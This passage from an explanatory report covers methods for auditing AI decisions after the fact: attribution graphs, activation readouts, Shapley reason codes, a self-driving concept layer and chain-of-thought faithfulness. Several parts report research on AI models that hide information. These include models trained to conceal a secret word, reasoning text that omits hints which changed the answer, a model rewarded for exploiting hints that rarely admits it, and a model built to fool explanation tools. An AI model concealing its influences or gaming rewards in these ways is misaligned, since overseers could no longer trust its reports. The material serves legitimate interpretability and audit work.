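Most of the human effort goes into reading features and grouping them, and language models can now do much of this. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) puts the manual work at one to two researcher-hours per graph, but this figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues and is not an independent measurement.

The pipeline prompts a commercial language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe each feature based on five examples of text that activate it and the tokens it makes more or less likely. The model then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named supernodes. The remaining features follow in batches of 50, and a last pass merges duplicates and drops irrelevant groups. The process costs 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph of up to about 80 nodes, and 61 cents for a denser one of about 585.

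Patel and colleagues tested the pipeline on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The intermediate step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the rest. In 97 cases the pipeline produced a supernode for the right state or country. In two of the other three it missed features that were present, and in the third the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, including on questions the model had originally got wrong.

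These results come from the heavily pruned graphs, which take fewer resources to produce, and the researchers already knew which step they were looking for, whereas an investigator usually would not. For a more open search, Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had another language model select the ten most interesting graphs, and judged two of those worth presenting.

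The pipeline did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the approximate size of the sum while others work out its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit intact. The label "addition" would be correct for all these features but would not help explain the error. People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

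The labels may be coarse partly because the pipeline doesn't use information about where in the prompt a feature is active or how it connects to other features. Patel and colleagues describe an alternative by Birardi and Paulo, probe prompting, in which a language model writes a set of prompts related to the original and software groups features by how they respond across the set. For the Dallas sentence, one of these prompts might be about Houston. A feature that responds to both cities is more likely to be about Texas than about Dallas.

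*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process and works directly with the model's own neurons, so it doesn't need a transcoder. Across a set of related prompts, it calculates how much each token contributed to each neuron's activation and how much each neuron contributed to each candidate answer. It then groups neurons with similar results, though a person still has to set the number of groups. One language model proposes descriptions of each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from each description alone. The system uses these predictions to score the descriptions and choose the best one. Like the original method, ADAG does not trace how attention patterns form.

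On the Dallas question, the open model Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Switching off the group that ADAG labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Switching off the "capital city first token" group made the model answer "Texas" instead. These results agree with an earlier analysis done by hand.

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3 32B, which has about 32 billion weights, roughly 16 times as many as Gemma-2-2B. Switching off most groups individually again had little effect. Switching off "Austin Dallas capital" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100 per cent to 2.6 per cent, but switching off a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced it to 1.0 per cent. Arora and colleagues interpret this second group as a general one for capitals, but an investigator who had only the label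 would have had no reason to connect it with Austin. The method can therefore run on a larger model, at least for a short question whose mechanism is already familiar, but this does not settle whether labels like these can serve as reasons for a decision.

The experiment closest to an incident investigation concerns dangerous medical advice. In an earlier study, researchers had found a prompt to which Llama 3.1 8B sometimes gives a harmful answer. A hurried user complains of "ridiculous" advice and mentions five leftover pills, and the model recommends taking all five. Arora and colleagues traced about 150 variants of this prompt, then altered groups of neurons while the model answered the original. Without changes, 28 per cent of its answers were harmful. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this to 88 per cent, so these neurons normally help prevent the harmful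 answer. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90 per cent, and switching them off lowered it to 12 per cent.

An investigator could use that result because it links a particular word to the failure and identifies a safeguard that was too weak. But switching off the "pills" neurons also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5 to 21 per cent, so the change disrupted more than the safeguard. Like repeated replays, the experiment also shows a tendency rather than what happened in one particular answer.

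### The cost of a 500-token answer

Tracing all of a disputed 500-token answer, about a page of text, takes 500 graphs. At one to two hours per graph, one researcher would need 500 to 1,000 hours to label them by hand, or roughly three to six months of full-time work. Patel and colleagues' pipeline would label them for about $305, at 61 cents a graph.

The $305 pays only for GPT-5 mini to describe and group the features. Patel and colleagues used transcoders that other researchers had already published for Gemma-2-2B. For a model without published transcoders, someone would first have to train them, which would take hundreds or thousands of processor-hours, or use neurons instead, as ADAG does.

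Computing the graphs also takes processor time, though probably not much for short texts. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 two-digit additions in about six hours on four processors, or under nine seconds of processor time per addition. The work grows with the number of active features. With 235 active features per token, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700, and the total would exceed 120,000 by the end of a 500-token answer. Ameisen and colleagues can reduce the work by tracing only the most influential features, but this makes the graph less complete.

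Causal tests and human review are likely to take more time. On 15 reference graphs, the pipeline produced about eight supernodes per graph. At that rate, suppressing each supernode once in 500 graphs would take about 4,000 runs of the model. If the model is small, a computer can do this overnight, but a person has to interpret each result. Even at ten minutes per graph, the review would take about 83 hours. The reviewer would then still need to combine 500 separate diagrams into one account of the answer.

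An investigator would trace only the tokens that matter, such as the word "refused" or the amount of a payment. Tracing five such tokens by hand would take five to ten hours. Choosing them requires judgement, because the model may have determined the outcome earlier in the text, as it did with "rabbit". A credit model that outputs a single score avoids this problem because it needs only one graph. But Nubank's model processes transaction histories far longer than the prompts of tens of words that Anthropic's researchers found manageable.

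### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

The number of possible circuits in a network is a more basic difficulty, and cheaper labels do not remove it. Suppose an investigator has a pruned graph of 80 nodes and wants the smallest group of nodes that is enough to produce the disputed output. There are 2⁸⁰ possible groups, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about 38 billion years.

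A search with many possibilities is not necessarily hard, because there may be a shortcut that avoids checking them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham investigated whether circuit discovery has such a shortcut. They proved that many versions of the search are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, meaning that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Some versions remain intractable even if an approximate answer would do, but some more modest questions about circuits can be answered efficiently.

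These worst-case results show that some networks are too hard for any efficient method, but a particular trained network may be much easier. Finding the shortest delivery route is hard in a similar sense, yet delivery companies find good routes every day. Circuit tracing similarly ranks nodes by estimated influence and drops the low-ranked ones instead of searching for the smallest circuit. Its documented failures so far come from transcoder errors, fixed attention patterns and the limits of human attention, not from worst-case hardness.

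The proofs matter more for what an expert can claim. If she reports that a set of features is enough to produce the refusal, another expert can check this by running the model with only those features active. A single run cannot confirm a claim that the set is the smallest or the only one, and there may be no practical way to rule out alternatives. The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" shows that alternatives exist even in a very simple case.

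## Turning internal signals into reasons people can use

An investigator tracing a refused loan might find hundreds of active features, but the applicant needs a sentence she can understand. The investigator must first turn activations into labelled features, such as "payday lender", and then combine the features into an account of the decision, for example that four payments to payday lenders in February pushed the risk score past the cut-off. Finally, they turn the account into a reason the applicant can act on, such as "recent use of short-term credit".

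Each step loses information. A feature can be weakly or strongly active and may respond to several kinds of text, but its label is one short phrase. The account leaves out weaker influences and anything the tracing method missed. The reason omits the amounts, so the applicant cannot tell whether three payments would have been acceptable.

Whether a reason is usable also depends on who needs it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that a refused applicant may want to strengthen her next application or to contest a flawed premise. "Recent use of short-term credit" helps her strengthen the next application. To contest the decision, she needs to know which four payments the network counted, because one of them may have gone to a landlord with a similar name.

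In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) distinguish explanations that only name the inputs behind a decision from explanations of how the system used them. For example, "income mattered" only names an input, while "we refuse applicants who earn less than 30,000" gives a rule that an applicant can check against her payslip. For forensic and compliance work, they want explanations that come from the decision process itself and also cover how training produced that process. They warn that a reader may be unable to tell such an explanation from a plausible story constructed afterwards.

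### How a feature gets its label

Training a transcoder does not reward features for being meaningful, so a person or a language model has to label each feature afterwards from the texts that activate it most. Researchers then test the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

Suppose the texts that activate a feature most strongly are all bank letters about missed mortgage payments. The label "missed mortgage payment" is too narrow if the feature also responds, less strongly, to overdue phone bills. "Financial trouble" is too broad if the feature stays inactive on texts about bankruptcy. Both labels are wrong if the feature responds instead to the phrase "we regret to inform you", which opens every letter.

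A wrong label can still predict a feature's activity well enough to pass the test. Suppose a feature responds to a particular phrase but is labelled "missed mortgage payment". If most of the test texts containing that phrase are also about missed payments, the label will predict the feature's activity well, but it may stop doing so when the data change. Šekrst and Geld repeat a warning from the OpenAI researchers who first automated the procedure, that the test cannot distinguish what a feature does from something that merely correlates with it.

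An investigator can tell the two explanations apart by testing the feature on new texts, such as a casual message about a missed mortgage payment and a formal letter regretting a cancelled concert. They should also check how active the feature was in the disputed case. If its activation reaches 50 on the bank letters but reached only 4 on the applicant's transactions, the label describes texts that may have little in common with her transactions. These checks might take a few minutes per feature, or many hours for a graph with hundreds of nodes.

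### Reading activations out as text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that trained researchers have to interpret attribution graphs and the output of similar tools. Several recent methods instead produce words directly from activations.

The simplest of these, the Jacobian lens, comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activations h at one layer would change the final layer, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a table J for that layer. The model already has a table W that converts its final activations into a score for every token, so the readout is

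token scores = W × norm(J × h)

where norm rescales the numbers. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. When a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the list included "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the model had begun its answer. For 1,000 milligrams, a standard dose, it included "safe".

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by changing the patterns it reads. They asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. They then recorded a fuller pattern for each concept and split it into the part the lens can express and the remainder. Swapping the first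 part worked in 59 per cent of trials and swapping the remainder in 5 per cent, even though the remainder made up about 93 per cent of the pattern's variance.

The swaps show that the lens finds what the model is ready to report, but a decision can also depend on other information. In another test, the model had to continue a passage where the next word should be an adjective. It produced one, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the readout unless the question asked for the part of speech. A credit model could similarly use an applicant's district without "district" appearing in the readout, so an investigator cannot treat a word's absence as evidence that the model did not use the concept. The basic lens also covers only single-token concepts, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

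An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. This took 10 processor-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion, far less than a transcoder needs. They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hide something, where the right answer was known. In one group, the models hinted at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

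An oracle that is wrong four times out of five can still suggest leads, but it answers just as readily when it has little evidence, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles (2026)* adds that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. An investigator who already has the transcript would learn nothing new from that answer. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the word is not in the text.

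Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two networks. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match. The match is measured by

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean)

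so 0 means that the text was no help and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The trained networks reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method has already helped in something close to an after-the-fact audit. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. References to Russian appeared in the readouts well before the answer began, and in one case before any plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples with prompts that had been translated into English and answers that had not. The training data, which anyone with access can inspect, are much better evidence than the readouts.

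Readouts also contain made-up details. The readout for a text about Korean historical records included a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. But they could check claims only against the input text, so they had no way to check a claim such as that the model believed the user was Russian.

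Šekrst and Geld object that a close reconstruction shows only that the words identify the activation. A postcode identifies a street without describing it, and a readout could likewise let the second network reconstruct the right numbers while misdescribing what they do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some causal evidence from an experiment in which the model's instructions rewarded even numbers. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the readout and converted that edit into a change in the activations, the model chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activations influenced the choice, but argue that they might represent the instructions rather than a belief, a difference that could matter in a dispute over what a system "knew".

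### Readouts and the question of cause

An investigator usually wants to know what caused an output, and the readouts have done poorly at showing this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a small open model 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they removed the misleading square and asked it again to see whether the answer changed. They then had another language model judge from the readout alone whether the square had influenced the answer.

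Bazzani and Mossing improved the method by giving it activations from more layers and tokens and by rewarding true claims. The readouts became more accurate about the text, but no better at identifying the influence of the square. Longer training did not help with that either, and made some other kinds of readout worse. The reward for true claims could only be used briefly, because with longer use the readouts became vague and hedged.

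*Would this change your answer? (2026)* tested several such tools on a similar question, whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. When the edit did change behaviour, only 0.6 per cent of the prose readouts contained an explicit causal claim. Most mentioned both the concept and the behaviour, but the reader had to infer the connection.

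An investigator who can replay the decision can make the edit and see the result, so they don't need a readout to predict it. Readouts are more useful for deciding which edit to try, as in the Russian case. Even then, a capable language model that reads only the transcript may do as well. Bazzani and Mossing's small model identified an essay writer's native language better from readouts than from the essay, but Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than the small model had.

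### Dividing a score among the inputs

For a credit score, an investigator can skip the internal features and ask how much each input contributed. A common answer is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. It requires a baseline, a reference applicant with whom to compare the real one. For any set S of inputs, let v(S) be the model's score when the inputs in S have the real applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. With n inputs in total, forming the set N, the contribution of input i is

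φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N \ {i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in score when input i switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's. That change can depend on which inputs have already switched, so the formula averages it over every order of switching. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

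With n inputs that can each have two values, an exact calculation needs the scores for 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,048,576 for 20 inputs. Nubank's model takes roughly a hundredth of a second per customer. At that speed, one processor would need about three hours for 20 inputs and more than 300 years for 40. That model has 291 conventional inputs besides the transactions.

Software therefore estimates the values, often by drawing random orders and averaging the changes. A thousand orders of 291 inputs take about 291,000 runs, or around 50 minutes on one processor at the same speed. Halving the random error takes four times as many orders. This is manageable for one disputed loan, but if two inputs contribute almost equally, their ranking can change from one estimate to the next, which can change the "main" reason given for the refusal.

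Mixing two people's values can also create applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model's scores for these applicants still count towards the average, although its training gave it no basis for scoring them.

A contribution also doesn't show the applicant what would have changed the result. Suppose a lender approves only people who pass both an income test and a debt test, and she fails both. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and the baseline applicant passes, each input contributes −½. She would have to fix both problems to be approved, although the equal contributions may seem to imply that fixing either one would get her halfway to approval.

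### The choice behind a reason code

The law requires some lenders to give reasons when they refuse an application. They often use reason codes, which are short standard statements such as "income too low". One way to produce these is to rank the model's inputs by how much each contributed to the refusal, then translate the top few into codes. The ranking depends on the baseline, the reference values against which contributions are measured, even when the model is simple enough for anyone to follow.

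Suppose a model scores applicants as 3 × income + 2 × tenure, where tenure is time with the current employer and both inputs are in convenient units. An applicant with an income of 1 and a tenure of 0 scores 3. Because the model only adds up weighted inputs, each input's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from the baseline. Against a baseline with an income of 2 and a tenure of 1, income contributes 3 × (1 − 2) = −3 and tenure contributes 2 × (0 − 1) = −2.

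| Baseline (income, tenure) | Baseline score | Income's contribution | Tenure's contribution | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 8 | −3 | −2 | Income too low |
| (1.5, 2) | 8.5 | −1.5 | −4 | Tenure too short |

A lender explaining a credit decision might use either the average applicant or the average approved customer as the baseline for comparison. Both calculations are correct, and the lender could defend either. The model doesn't determine which comparison the applicant should receive, so a person has to choose. An investigator checking the lender's reason codes therefore needs both the model and a record of which baseline the lender used.

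The lender could avoid the baseline by telling the applicant what would have led to approval. If the cut-off is 5, she could have qualified with an income of about 1.67 or a tenure of 1. But someone has to decide which of these to tell her, perhaps by judging which is easier to achieve. Following such advice may also raise her score without making her more likely to repay. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes how borrowers can improve their debt ratio, and so their score, by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before.

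The ranking of reasons also depends on how the lender groups inputs. Suppose income contributes −3 and five measures of spending contribute −1 each. Income ranks first if each input is listed separately, but spending ranks first, with −5, if the lender combines its five measures under one reason code. A model with hundreds of inputs allows many such groupings.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

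In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should avoid most of this translation by using models that people can read. She points out that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot match it completely. If it did, it would be the same model in readable form, and nobody would need the opaque one. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90 per cent of cases is wrong on the other 10 per cent, and an applicant cannot easily tell which group she is in.

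Rudin argues that when the data come as a table of meaningful inputs, such as age, income and past offences, opaque models are usually not much more accurate than simple ones, so accuracy doesn't usually justify their opacity. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. A model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can see at once if the court has entered the wrong number of offences in such a model, but could easily miss an error among the many inputs of a proprietary tool.

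For credit decisions based on a modest table of inputs, this argument is hard to counter, and the lender should have to show that its opaque model performs better. The argument is weaker where inputs such as pixels or word fragments mean little on their own, and no short list of rules recognises pedestrians from raw sensor data or writes fluent text. Rudin limits her accuracy claim to structured data, though her group has also built image classifiers that justify a label by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. A deep network still computes the similarity, so a person can see which parts matched but may not know how they are alike. Nubank's model falls between these cases because it uses both tabular inputs and inputs that mean little on their own.

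*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which predates Rudin's paper, argues that explaining an opaque model afterwards can provide useful information without any loss of accuracy, and that people often explain their own decisions in the same way. The weights of a simple model can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age or a weak immune system.

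The essay also describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If "asthma, therefore lower risk" appears in a readable model, a doctor can spot the problem and remove the rule, which supports Rudin's argument. But the rule would accurately explain why the model rated a patient as low-risk and still be a dangerous reason to delay her treatment.

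By the time of an after-the-fact audit, the lender has already chosen its model. An investigator could train a readable model on the same data, but its workings would not explain the disputed decision. Comparing the two models could show whether the lender gained any accuracy by using one it could not explain. Even with a readable model, the lender would need to choose a baseline before issuing a reason code.

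### Whether explanations help people judge a decision

A correct explanation may not improve anyone's judgement. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) summarises several experiments on this question, with mostly discouraging results. Bussone and colleagues found that users of clinical decision-support systems tended to rely on the system's recommendation over their own expertise. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much, so technical training does not reliably prevent these mistakes.

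Simplifying an explanation does not reliably make it more useful. Narayanan and colleagues found that more complex explanations made people slower and less satisfied, but not necessarily less accurate. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, simpler and more transparent models did not necessarily help people understand how the model would behave, and transparency could even make them worse at correcting its mistakes. A judge who is shown every weight in a credit model might therefore be less likely to notice that its answer is clearly wrong.

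These studies are only indirect evidence about audits. Most participants were using a model to help with a task, whereas a claimant or judge examines one past decision and has a reason to look for faults. The studies also predate the prose readouts, which sound more like testimony than a list of weights does and might be easier to trust too much. Šekrst and Geld fear that a regulator could take a readout as the model's true thoughts, or treat the absence of a suspicious readout as proof that nothing was wrong.

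Hong and colleagues' interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies suggest that explanation in practice happens more through discussion than through handing over a document. People who build a model, people who check it for faults and people who use it compare their understanding of how it works and question one another. An applicant refused credit with a one-line reason code cannot do this unless the lender gives her someone to question who can change the inputs and run the model again.

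## Testing whether an explanation is true

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental self-driving car that kept stopping next to a traffic cone during tests away from public roads. The safety driver concluded that it was stopping for the cone. Researchers removed the cone and repeated the test, and the car stopped in the same place. The study is by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the driverless-car company Motional, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

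The driver's explanation was plausible, since cones usually mark something a car should avoid. But it failed a causal test similar to changing only the debt figure on a refused loan application, or suppressing the "Texas" features inside Claude.

### The car that stopped without a cone

The car's planner takes a description of the scene, generates several candidate paths and turns each one into a list of numbers, z. In the original network, a last layer R computes a score for each path, r = R(z), according to how closely it resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score. Since z has no readable meaning, Kenny and colleagues replaced R with two steps:

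c = C(z), then r′ = R′(c)

C estimates how strongly the scene matches labelled concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". R′ then scores the path from these estimates alone. The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged and trained the new layers to rank paths as the old layer did. In simulation, driving performance changed by less than 1 per cent.

The value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped at the cone, although there was no vehicle ahead. Without the cone, this value and the car's speed followed almost the same course as before. The two comparisons scored 1.12 and 1.6 on the researchers' measure of the difference between recordings, while random events differed by more than 200 on average.

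Removing the cone showed that the car would stop without it. The evidence that the imaginary vehicle caused the stop comes mainly from the system's design, because the planner chooses a path using only the concept values. A more direct test would replay the recorded scene with the "approaching stopped vehicle" value forced close to zero and the other concepts unchanged, then check whether the planner chose to keep driving.

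Kenny and colleagues call these explanations causally faithful. This is true of the values, which determine the choice of path, but their names are less reliable. On new data, the classifier detected an average of 77 per cent of the scenes that carried a given label, but only 23 per cent of its detections were correct. A value named "approaching stopped vehicle" may therefore respond to many things other than stopped vehicles. Kenny and colleagues also acknowledge that the network cannot explain why it matched the scene to that concept, so the cause of the false detection remains unknown.

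In another test the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the "close to cyclist" value stayed below 1 per cent throughout. The driver responded by starting the self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car. The researchers knew where to look because of the low reading, but the reading alone could not have established what went wrong, because a poor classifier might also miss a cyclist whom the planner had taken into account.

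To see whether such explanations help other people, Kenny and colleagues showed 120 online participants reconstructions of three events from the tests. Those who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first belief (average rating 3.37) than those who saw a generic explanation (5.46). This shows that people will give up a wrong belief when they see a better one, but not that they would notice if the concept explanation was wrong.

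The version in *Nature* reports different user studies. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one involved 9 Motional experts and 30 other people, and another compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering, using data from 99 participants. The explanations helped people predict what the car would do, including during surprising events. It is still unknown whether they would prevent crashes.

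The researchers tested one type of planner in a few situations. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes it as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, so there may have been more for the explanations to reveal than in a better planner. The Czech site Centrum.cz notes that several authors had ties to Motional and that the method is the subject of a patent application. The authors disclose both facts.

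The main limit of a concept layer in an after-the-fact audit is that the developer must have built it in before the incident. If an investigator added one after a crash, the result would be a new network, and the layer would explain only that network's choices. Similarly, a readable credit model trained after a loan refusal cannot explain why the original model refused the loan.

### How a causal test can mislead

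Changing a factor may have no effect on the outcome even if that factor mattered. If a loan applicant fails both the income test and the debt test, an investigator who corrects one at a time will see no change and may wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The investigator can avoid this mistake by correcting both together, then varying each one while the other stays corrected. Similarly, the cone and the imaginary vehicle might each have been enough to stop the car. The nearly identical recordings make this unlikely, because a cone that affected the planner would probably have changed the concept values.

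It can also be hard to change one factor while holding everything else fixed. The car in Kenny and colleagues' study repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver blamed the zone. The concept display indicated nearby parked cars instead. When the driver moved the car further from them, the "close to another vehicle" value fell and the car drove on. This supports the display's explanation, but moving the car also changed its position relative to the zone. Removing the parked cars and leaving the test car where it was would have distinguished between the two explanations.

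Recorded inputs are easier to control than a road, but language models add another difficulty because their output varies from run to run. Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice in 30 per cent of runs with a suspect document and 20 per cent without it. A common rule of thumb for the number of runs needed in each condition is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. Here that gives 16 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.1² = 300 runs with the document and 300 without. This gives the investigator about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A document that raised the rate from 5 to 90 per cent would stand out after about ten runs of each kind.

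### Post-hoc explanations that failed

Causal tests have a longer history with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision. A common kind for image classifiers is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested several saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change. Some methods passed, but others produced nearly the same maps as before. Those maps traced the outlines of objects in the image, which made them look convincing whether or not the network used the outlines.

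Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a developer could deceive two popular explanation methods. Both methods alter a person's data many times and observe how the model's output changes, but many of the altered records look unlike real people. Slack and colleagues built a model that recognised these artificial records and used a harmless input to decide about them, while using race to decide about real people. The explanations therefore often named the harmless input as the most important. An investigator can avoid being deceived this way by changing only the disputed input in real applicants' records and checking that the altered records still look like real applications.

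Explanations produced in good faith can also conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared popular explanation methods on the same predictions and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction. The data scientists interviewed for the study had no principled way to choose between the methods and often relied on personal preference. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since methods can measure different things, just as two baselines can give two correct reason codes. But a lender that can choose its method after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the least embarrassing explanation, so an investigator needs to know whether the lender fixed its method in advance.

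### What a model's reasoning text leaves out

A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, is the easiest explanation to obtain. If the developer has kept it, an investigator can read it in minutes without access to the model. However, the model can be influenced by something that does not appear in the text, even though the text often looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

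Researchers measure this by planting a cause. They first give the model a multiple-choice question on its own. They then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches from C to A, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is then

runs in which the text mentions the hint ÷ runs in which the hint changed the answer

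*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six types of hint to test whether models disclose what influenced their answers. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning text mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. Reasoning texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence that it was complete.

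*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models with 7 billion to 685 billion weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 per cent of those that included one. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did.

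The rate also depended on the type of hint. It was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency, at 35.5 per cent, and for hints that invited the model to agree with someone, at 53.9 per cent. Young had expected the models to be least open about hints hidden in metadata or in material that revealed how the answers would be graded. Hints that invite agreement could easily arise in a dispute. If a loan officer adds "I would turn this one down" to an application, a model might recommend refusal and mention only the applicant's debts.

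These percentages are imprecise. When Young used three methods to classify the texts from the same 10,276 cases, the overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited the model to agree, the agreement score between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the changed answers may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Young ran the models at temperature 0 through a shared online service, and Thinking Machines Lab's experiments show that identical requests can get different answers under such conditions. If a model switched to the hinted answer by chance, its explanation would be right to leave out the hint but would be scored as unfaithful.

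By a simple keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, an investigator who has only the final answer lacks much of the evidence, so developers should store the reasoning text too.

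A suspicious passage in a model's reasoning text is a good reason to test a possible cause, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Young summarises two results that point in opposite directions. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that its reasoning text mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. This would suggest that troubling influences usually show up. But when Chen and colleagues used training that rewarded a model for exploiting hints, its reasoning text mentioned the exploitation less than 2 per cent of the time. An investigator usually cannot know which situation a disputed case resembles.

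Baker and colleagues argue that reasoning text can be useful for monitoring even if it does not match the internal computation, because it can still correlate with dangerous behaviour. That makes it reasonable to read the text to catch problems across thousands of runs. An audit of one decision needs stronger evidence, because a correlation that usually holds may fail in that case.

Investigators can also test whether the reasoning text affects the answer by editing it. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning texts short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them, then checked whether the model's answers changed. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. If an investigator deletes a paragraph about the applicant's debts and the model still recommends refusal every time, that paragraph probably wasn't needed for the decision. To run this test, the investigator must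 be able to make the model continue from edited text, which some commercial services do not allow.

### Looking for an objective that someone planted

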